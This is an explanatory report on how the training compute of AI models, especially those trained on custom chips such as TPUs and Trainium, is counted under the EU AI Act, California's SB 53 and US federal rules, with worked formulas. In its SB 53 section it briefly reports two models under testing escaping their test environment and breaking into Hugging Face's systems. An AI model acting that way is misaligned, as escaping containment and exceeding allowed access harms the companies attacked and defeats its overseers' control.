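# Counting the training compute of AI models built on custom chips for regulatory thresholds

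## Why laws count training operations, and what custom chips change

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to produce an AI model. Several laws use that total to determine which models fall under their stricter rules. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act and 10^26 in both California's SB 53 and the since-revoked US Executive Order 14110. Developers of models above the threshold have duties that vary by law, such as reporting to the authorities and assessing what harm a model could do.

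Governments don't measure these operations directly, so somebody has to calculate the total. Much of the information needed to do this is public for models trained on Nvidia chips, because many companies buy and test them. But Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed, in its own data centers, and Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on chips designed by Amazon and Google. The calculation is the same for these chips, but fewer people have the numbers it requires.

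### Operations and speeds

An operation here is one addition or multiplication. Most AI training uses numbers with a fractional part, which computers store in "floating-point" form, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. An AI model consists largely of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. During training, chips multiply and add to compute the model's output from the data, compare that output with the desired output, and then multiply and add again to calculate how each parameter should change.

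FLOP counts operations, while FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Industry usage blurs the distinction. For example, Google Cloud lists the peak compute of its TPU v4 chip as 275 "teraflops", meaning 275 trillion operations per second.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. One A100 would therefore need about a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the Californian one.

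Chips also run well below their peak throughput, the speed they would reach if their arithmetic units were never idle, because they have to wait for data from memory and from each other. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, gives 30% of peak as a good rule of thumb for training on Nvidia hardware. The table below assumes that each of three clusters averages 30% over the whole run, counting only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. The speeds of the two newer chips, the H100 and the GB200, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which describes how that research group estimates the computing capacity of the leading developers.

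| Cluster | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s, 16-bit | 4 months | 3.4 years |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 2 days | 20 days |
| 100,000 GB200s, 8-bit | 18 hours | 8 days |

With 16-bit arithmetic, the times in the last two rows roughly double. Even so, 10^26 operations is no longer far out of reach. Judging by remarks from OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs of the generation in the bottom row. At one point the article mistakenly refers to 100,000 server racks instead of 100,000 GPUs. A rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so a compute estimate based on that sentence would be 72 times too high.

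### The stages of training

Developers train a large model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, which gives it most of its general knowledge. In fine-tuning, training continues on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt is called a rollout, and producing rollouts also takes operations, even before training changes any parameters.

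Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count pretraining alone. Fine-tuning, they reported, usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining and at most about 14%, apart from one small robotics model. They added that developers fine-tune the same model over and over, often in other companies, and that a fresh count each time would be a heavy burden for little gain. (The EU AI Act takes the opposite course and counts later stages as well.)

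The percentages may not hold for current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to major investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). The announcement doesn't measure their shares of compute, but it suggests that reinforcement learning and alignment may account for more than 1%.

### Chips for sale and custom chips

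An accelerator is a chip with a very large number of arithmetic units that work in parallel, which suits the repeated multiplication and addition in AI training. The best known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which the company sells to almost anyone who can pay, subject to export rules.

A company develops a custom accelerator for its own use. Google put its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) into production in 2016 and buys the chips through the semiconductor company Broadcom. Amazon's counterpart for training is Trainium. Both companies also rent their chips to cloud customers. Google has done so since 2018 and, as Patel and colleagues describe, began arranging sales of complete TPU systems to outside firms in 2025. "Custom" is therefore a matter of degree. For counting operations, who made a chip matters less than who else can see what it does.

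Nvidia designs the chips OpenAI uses to train its models. It publishes their specifications to sell them, and thousands of other customers can check those specifications. OpenAI rents the chips from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, so at least one outside business has records of how many chips OpenAI had and for how long. For Gemini, Google designs the accelerator, runs the data center and trains the model. According to Heim and Koessler, one advantage of compute is that a cloud provider can verify a developer's usage without seeing the model or its data. That works only when the provider and the developer are different companies.

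Anthropic falls somewhere in between, renting most of its capacity from companies that also compete with it. It warns in its share prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute requirements, as reported by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. This helps regulators somewhat, because usage records exist outside the developer. Chip specifications are less consistently available. Google publishes peak speeds for the TPUs it rents out, but Amazon has not published the power draw of its Trainium2 chip, so Epoch AI had to estimate it from data center figures.

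Epoch AI's documentation gives the fullest picture of who uses which chips. It measures capacity in "H100 equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same peak throughput in 8-bit arithmetic. The totals include chips used to serve customers as well as those used to train models.

| Developer | Main chips | Main owners of the chips | Capacity at end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents (90% range) |
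|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) |
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs, some Nvidia GPUs | Google | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Amazon, Google; from 2026 also SpaceX and CoreWeave | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) |
| Meta | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Meta | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Nvidia GPUs | SpaceX | 0.64 (0.59–0.79) |

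Google is the clearest case of training on custom chips. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* names TPUs as the training hardware, and Patel and colleagues write that Google trained every version of Gemini up to that one on TPUs alone. Google DeepMind (2026) also lists TPUs as the training hardware for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robot-control model built on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, and most of it was TPUs.

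In April 2026, Anthropic said it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, with Amazon as its primary training partner (Anthropic, 2026). Later that month, it said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips for Claude. The prospectus adds AMD GPUs to the list and describes software that assigns each workload to a type of chip, so the training compute total for a single model may have to combine work done on chips with different speeds.

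OpenAI has so far relied on Nvidia chips. In June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which it developed with Broadcom for inference (running finished models). Training a model with reinforcement learning also involves generating large amounts of output, so a chip built for inference could be used for part of training.

Little is documented outside this group. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* lists a few models trained on a mix of chips, including Amazon's Nova Pro, which used Trainium and Nvidia chips, and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.0 Titan, which used Nvidia and Huawei Ascend chips.

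### Why legislators chose compute

A law on the most capable AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before release. Training compute is useful for this partly because it is related to capability. Researchers have found regularities, called scaling laws, in how a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises, and models with lower error tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. Compute is therefore linked to risk only indirectly. Heim and Koessler trace the link from compute to error, from error to capability, and from capability to risk. They describe each step as imprecise and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

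Training runs that use more compute also cost more. In 2024, the computing for a run of 10^25 operations cost an estimated $7 million, and for a run of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts university groups and small firms. Those prices are now out of date, and as the cost per operation falls, more developers cross a fixed threshold each year.

A developer plans a large training run in detail and can estimate its total compute before it starts, whereas nobody can test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report published by the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) build on this by proposing that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pretraining. Compute is also hard to game. A company can train a model for a particular test,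 or make it underperform, but with a given set of methods it cannot cut the compute much without getting a weaker model.

The main objection to compute thresholds is that methods improve. Better algorithms get the same capability from fewer operations, so a threshold that caught the most capable models one year may miss equally capable models a few years later. Techniques applied after pretraining add to the problem. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The AI researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds could quickly become obsolete for reasons like these.

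Heim and Koessler accept that efficiency improves but dispute what follows from it. They think a threshold should serve only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of each model would then determine what safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessment from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU, even though the number of users is not itself the risk. They expect the link between compute and capability to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to change the threshold or add other criteria.

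The reply works for models that cross the threshold without being dangerous, because the closer look will clear them. But a dangerous model below the threshold never gets that look unless another rule requires it. The filter therefore depends on keeping the threshold current, and Heim and Koessler list reasons both to lower it over time and to raise it.

### Four unknowns

Heim and Koessler also thought the exact method of measurement was not critical, because the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a twofold error equals six months of growth. Their view is reasonable for a developer on its way to ten times the threshold. But for a run that finishes near the threshold, a twofold error decides whether the law applies, and each of four quantities can contribute an error of about that size.

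Estimates of training compute start with the chip's peak throughput. Nvidia publishes this figure in data sheets that competitors and customers scrutinize, but the figure for a custom accelerator comes from the company that designed it, which may also have developed the model being assessed.

The peak also depends on the number format, which is how the chip stores and multiplies numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 8-bit format FP8 and about half as many in 16-bit formats. For the TPU v4, Google Cloud gives 275 trillion for both the 16-bit format BF16 and 8-bit integers. An outsider who knows the chip but not the format may therefore misjudge the H100's peak by a factor of two but still get the TPU v4's right.

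Only the developer can directly measure utilization, the share of peak performance that a run achieves. Patel and colleagues expect skilled users of Google's TPUs to achieve higher utilization than users of Nvidia's current chips, which makes the 30% rule a doubtful guide for custom hardware. The utilization implied by a given speed also depends on the number format. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour. This implies that each chip averages about 710 trillion operations per second, which is a plausible 36% of its peak if the run uses 8-bit numbers, but 72% if it uses 16-bit numbers, which is implausible.

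The fourth unknown is scope, or which computation to count. The total could include only pretraining, or also fine-tuning, rollouts and the generation of synthetic training data. Better information about the chip does not settle this. If a developer used as many operations for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, leaving out reinforcement learning would halve the total.

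## What the American, European and Californian rules say

What to count is partly a legal question, because each law has its own wording for which operations count and which training they belong to. The laws also differ in the consequences of a high total. Of the three main texts, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force as of December 2026. The third, Executive Order 14110, was revoked in January 2025, but it used the 10^26 figure before California did, and parts of its wording reappear in the later laws.

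### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The official text (Federal Register, 2023) defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

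For reporting purposes, the order instead told Commerce to set technical conditions. Until Commerce did so, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

The order defined a floating-point operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers", and an integer operation as the same thing with whole numbers. Both counted, so a developer could not lower its total by training with 8-bit integers instead of 8-bit floating-point numbers. In programming, an assignment stores a value, so a literal count would include steps in which the chip does no arithmetic. Engineers don't count that way, and the peak speeds that chip makers publish cover only arithmetic. The order gave no counting method that would have settled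 whether to include assignments.

Companies above the threshold had to report on their current and planned training, including how they protected it from attack; on who held the model's parameters and how those were secured; and on the results of red-team tests, which are structured attempts to find flaws and dangerous behavior. A company had to calculate its training compute to find out whether it had to report, but the order didn't expressly require it to disclose the figure or the calculation.

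### The cluster test

The order's second trigger applied to computing clusters, whatever models they were used for. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, a cluster qualified if its machines were in a single data center and linked by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

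A cluster exactly at the limit would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations at its theoretical peak speed, and about 39 days at 30% of that speed.

The test uses the theoretical maximum speed, so the result depends on the number format but not on utilization. At the speeds given in the previous section, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and about 100,000 in 16-bit. The order did not specify a format, so the owner of 70,000 H100s could have concluded either that it had to report or that it didn't. Reaching the same threshold takes about 364,000 of Google's TPU v4 chips in either format. An owner that designed its own chips would also have supplied the peak speed used to determine whether it had to report.

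The order combined the two tests in a third provision, on cloud computing. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The order provisionally defined such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of the size described above. The reporting duty fell on the owner of the chips instead of the developer. It would not have applied to an American company that trains its own models in its own data centers, as Google does.

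### The proposed reporting rule and the revocation

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys of the defense industry, published a draft reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The rule would have applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organizations, including their foreign branches, and to anyone in the United States. Every quarter, they would have had to tell BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that they had under way or planned within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to affect zero to 15 companies, and noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

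The draft was more precise than the order about how to count operations. Chips do most of their training arithmetic in a combined step that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. BIS specified that this step counts as two operations and described this as the industry convention. Counting it as one would halve every total. Published peak speeds follow the same convention, so a developer could have used them without conversion.

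BIS also raised the network speed in the cluster test from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in one data center, so a company could not stay below the limit by spreading a fast-linked cluster over several buildings. The theoretical maximum was to be the speed "without sparsity". Sparsity is a feature that lets some chips skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed with sparsity.

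The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including pretraining and later stages such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. However, the reporting requirement applied to a training *run* of more than 10^26 operations, and the draft did not require developers to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have argued that it had nothing to report. The order's own threshold was harder to avoid this way because it applied to the computing power used to train the model.

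On January 26, 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey under the order to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models, and it collected information this way, according to the Federal Register notice. The answers are not public. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that keeps such information confidential unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defense. The quarterly reports never began because BIS had not issued a final rule by the time the order ended.

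President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. The White House confirmed the revocation in a letter to Congress (*Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). Executive Order 14179 then required officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked order (Federal Register, 2025).

The federal government returned to the subject in 2026 with Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to coordinate on assessing how advanced models might be used in offensive and defensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Such an assessment depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute.

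### The EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2, 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The duties fall on the "provider", roughly the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based, so they cover Google and Anthropic when those companies offer their models in the EU.

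European rules use two compute thresholds. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the lower one. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only indicative. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, because it can only play chess. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data.

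The Act itself sets the higher level. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" when the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. That makes it a model "with systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack.

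The Act defines a floating-point operation in nearly the same words as the American order, including "assignment". But Article 51(2) does not mention integer operations, which the order also counts. Read literally, it leaves out any part of a training run done in 8-bit integers, which several generations of TPU support.

Recital 111 explains "cumulative". Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that give its reasons; courts use them to interpret the law, but they create no duties. Under recital 111, the total includes compute used for activities intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. An annex to the guidelines sets out which activities to include and two ways to calculate the total, one based on hardware and one on the model's architecture.

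The phrase "before deployment" seems to conflict with another part of the guidelines. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, even after release. It expects a provider whose estimate falls below the threshold to keep monitoring compute throughout that lifecycle, in case the total later exceeds it. On this view, renaming an updated model does not restart the count.

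Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider estimated it, including any approximations. Two figures are enough for most models, but not for one very close to the threshold. For example, a total of 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP is over the threshold but rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which is not over it.

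A provider can try to rebut the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The best route is to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 until somebody changes it. A new model just above 10^25 may therefore have a reasonable case. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so the total still matters after the model has crossed it. The Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption, and the provider's duties continue while it decides.

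The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. This can catch dangerous models that the threshold misses, but the Commission first has to find out about them.

A company that modifies another company's model can take on a provider's duties. Under the guidelines, the usual sign is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a systemic-risk model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, that means more than 10^25 FLOP of further training.

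Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold by "delegated act", a measure it can adopt under the existing law without proposing a new one. It can add other indicators the same way, for example to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, was mainly about high-risk AI systems and did not propose changing the compute threshold.

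The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They matter a great deal in practice because the Commission alone enforces these rules, has been able to impose fines since August 2026, and has committed to following the interpretation set out in the guidelines.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom approved the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its main provisions depend on three definitions, which CounselStack reproduces in full.

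A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

A **frontier developer** is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model, and has used or intends to use that much computing power. The law can therefore cover a developer near the start of a training run, based on how much computing power it plans to use.

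A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Unlike the American order, SB 53 specifies which later training counts. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The statute doesn't define "material" or mention synthetic data. It also doesn't set a method of calculation or a permitted margin of error.

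A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's very large model does not become a frontier developer just because the original run counts toward the model's total. The definition of frontier developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". For example, a startup that adds 10^22 operations to an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 is not a frontier developer, even though the model is a frontier model.

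Some duties apply to the developer as a whole and others to each model. A large frontier developer must write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the framework to describe how the company identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and what it does about them. One framework can cover all the company's frontier models. Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

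The main duty for individual models is to publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must do this when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them, and large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation, so a model that stays inside the company needs no report. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

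It is easy to establish that a company such as Google is a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above 10^26 operations is enough. The harder calculations are for its smaller models, because each model's total determines whether that model needs a transparency report. SB 53 does not require the company to publish the total or send it to the state, so if Google concluded that a model had taken 9 × 10^25 operations, no official would automatically see the calculation.

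A company can also qualify as a frontier *developer* when it has only started training, but a frontier *model* is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so it is less clear how the model-level rules apply during a run. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models under internal testing had escaped their test environment in July and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident did not trigger the law's disclosure rules. A more exact compute total would not have changed this, because the rules depend on the kind of harm as well as the model's status. For example, unauthorized access to a model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

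By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update all three definitions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* says the definitions should keep up with technology, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The recommendations go to the Legislature, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition directly, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysis explains that the yearly recommendations replaced that power. Changing California's threshold therefore takes a new law, whereas the European Commission can change its own by delegated act.

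### New York, Illinois and the export rule

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as the inspiration for similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as requiring transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a larger one. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. A cost test would have raised another problem for custom chips, because a company that trains on its own hardware pays no market rent for it.

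The federal government also used 10^26 in an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which BIS published on January 15, 2025. Besides restricting exports of advanced chips, the rule would have required companies to get a license to export the parameters of closed models, those whose parameters the developer does not publish, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations.

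In spring 2026, this rule was unenforced but not formally rescinded, although people often describe it as rescinded. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) quotes an official agenda entry in which BIS "intends to rescind" parts of the rule and issue a simpler replacement. In March 2026, BIS withdrew a draft final rule from White House review. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that formal rescission was still planned after the withdrawal. Freifeld (2026) reports that Commerce was still debating new rules that month and had promised they would not resemble the Biden framework.

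### The texts compared

The table compares the order, the draft rule that would have carried it out, and the two laws in force.

| | Executive Order 14110 | Commerce's draft rule | EU AI Act and guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Operations named | Integer or floating-point | Computational operations, "e.g." integer or floating-point | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
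| Activities named | Training, with no list of stages | Any process of learning from data, including pretraining and fine-tuning | Pretraining, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and other work to improve capabilities | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications |
| Counting method | None | Multiply-and-add counts as two operations | Hardware-based or architecture-based estimate | None |
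| Precision of the reported figure | Not stated | Not stated | Two significant figures | No figure to report |
| Who receives the figure | Commerce receives reports on the model, but the order does not name the total | BIS receives notice of the run and may ask for details | European Commission | Nobody |
| Status in December 2026 | Revoked January 20, 2025 | Never took effect | In force | In force |

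Whether a model close to 10^26 operations exceeds a threshold can depend on which activities the rule names. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. In Europe, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, about eleven times the threshold, and pretraining alone would put the model far above it. Under Commerce's draft rule, no single run would have exceeded that rule's threshold.

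California's SB 53 covers the model only if generating the synthetic data counts as part of "computing for the original training run". The activities that the law names add up to 9 × 10^25, and including the data generation raises the total to 1.1 × 10^26. The statute supports excluding it somewhat better, since it lists later activities in detail and leaves this one out, but no provision rules out including it.

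## The two ways to calculate training compute

Whichever activities a law includes, someone has to work out how many operations each one took. Epoch AI's 2022 guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* found that the available tools for counting operations during training gave unreliable results, so developers and researchers calculate the total instead. They can do this from the size of the model and the amount of data it processed (the architecture-based approach) or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran (the hardware-based approach).

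### Calculating from the model

For large language models, the European Commission's guidelines give this architecture-based formula:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a word or part of a word.

The 6 comes from the arithmetic inside the model's layers. Suppose a layer turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers. It has a million parameters, one for each pair of input and output. To calculate one output, the chip multiplies each input by the matching parameter and adds up the results, which takes about 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions. All 1,000 outputs take 2 million operations, or two per parameter. Running data through the whole model this way is called the forward pass, and it takes about 2P operations per token.

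The backward pass works out how each parameter should change. It starts with the error in the model's output and goes back through the layers, and the chip makes two calculations at each layer:

- **How each parameter affected the error.** The chip multiplies the parameter's input by the error at its output, then adds the result to a running total for the current batch of tokens. This takes two operations per parameter.
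- **The error at the layer's inputs.** The previous layer needs this for its own calculations. The chip multiplies the output errors by the parameters and adds up the results, which again takes two operations per parameter.

The backward pass therefore takes about 4P operations per token, twice as many as the forward pass, and both passes together take 6P. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, which was written partly at Google DeepMind, derives the same result for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Updating the parameters also takes operations, but the chip does this only once per batch. A batch can contain millions of tokens, so the update adds a negligible number of operations per token.

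The derivation also shows when 6 is the wrong number. Parameters frozen during fine-tuning take four operations each per token, because the chip doesn't calculate how they should change. Generating a token in a rollout takes two operations per parameter, because it needs only a forward pass. If the model then trains on that token, the total is about eight operations per parameter.

D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. One model in the guidelines trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion. Using 61 billion would make the compute estimate 164 times too low.

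The guidelines' Model A is a simple example. It has 3.8 billion parameters and trained on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

### Mixture-of-experts models

The formula assumes that every token uses every parameter, as in "dense" models. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so P should include only the active parameters, those a single token uses.

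Counting all of a model's parameters, instead of only the active ones, can greatly increase the compute estimate. Suppose a model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Counting all of them gives 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the Californian one.

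The Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but it offers the formula only for some dense models. For other designs, its more general rule is to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each pass. Erben and colleagues say explicitly that only active parameters count, and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills in its database of AI models, follows the same rule.

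An outsider who knows only a model's total size and the number of tokens it was trained on can therefore calculate little more than an upper limit on its training compute.

### Attention over long texts

The formula 6 · P · D also leaves out part of attention, the step in which a transformer relates tokens to each other, such as a pronoun to the name it stands for. This part multiplies values calculated from the tokens without using parameters, so the formula doesn't count it. The uncounted work per token grows with the length of the text.

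How To Scale Your Model estimates the ratio of the compute for attention's dot products to the rest of the model's compute as T / 8W. T is the length of the text in tokens, and W is the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. The estimate assumes typical proportions between the parts of the model.

| Length of training text | Extra operations, width 8,192 | Extra operations, width 16,384 |
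|---|---|---|
| 8,192 tokens | 13% | 6% |
| 32,768 tokens | 50% | 25% |
| 131,072 tokens | 200% | 100% |

These figures count every pair of tokens. A language model normally relates each token only to earlier ones, so software that skips the unused pairs can save up to half of this work.

In practice, the correction has often been small because developers did most of their training on shorter texts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Most of its training texts were about 8,000 tokens long, and only about 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens. Erben and colleagues compare the simple result with a detailed calculation that accounts for text length and gives 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, so the simple formula is about 6% too low.

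They recommend the simple formula in most cases, but a detailed one if a developer trains mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could call for the detailed formula, since a single rollout can be very long.

The Commission's test for when to ignore this correction seems to contain a mistake. According to a footnote in the guidelines, the simple formula is adequate if a model has well over one *parameter* for every twelve tokens of input. For an input of 131,072 tokens, that means well over about 11,000 parameters, which even a tiny language model has. The test makes sense if it refers to the model's width instead. A model with a width of 8,192 would then fail the test at 131,072 tokens, which is consistent with the large correction in the table.

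### Calculating from the chips

The guidelines' hardware-based formula is:

C = N · L · H · U

- N is the number of chips.
- L is how long they run, in seconds.
- H is the peak throughput of one chip, in FLOP/s.
- U is the average utilization over that time.

The Commission defines N as the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", which includes TPUs, Trainium and any other custom accelerator. N and H must refer to the same unit, so a developer that counts servers instead of chips has to use the peak throughput of a whole server.

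The guidelines use this approach for Model H, a language model with 1 billion parameters. They don't give the number of chips or the length of the run separately, but the developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, which is N times L in hours. Multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50% utilization:

(1.33 × 10^9) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

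The guidelines give the result as 6.5 × 10^23. The 50% is an assumption the Commission carries over from an earlier example. At 25%, the total would be half as large.

Large runs rarely use the same number of chips throughout. When the number changes, the method in the guidelines is to apply the formula to each period separately and add the results. Suppose a developer uses 20,000 TPU v4 chips for 30 days and then 50,000 for 60 days, at 40% utilization. With a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the first period comes to 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the second to 2.85 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

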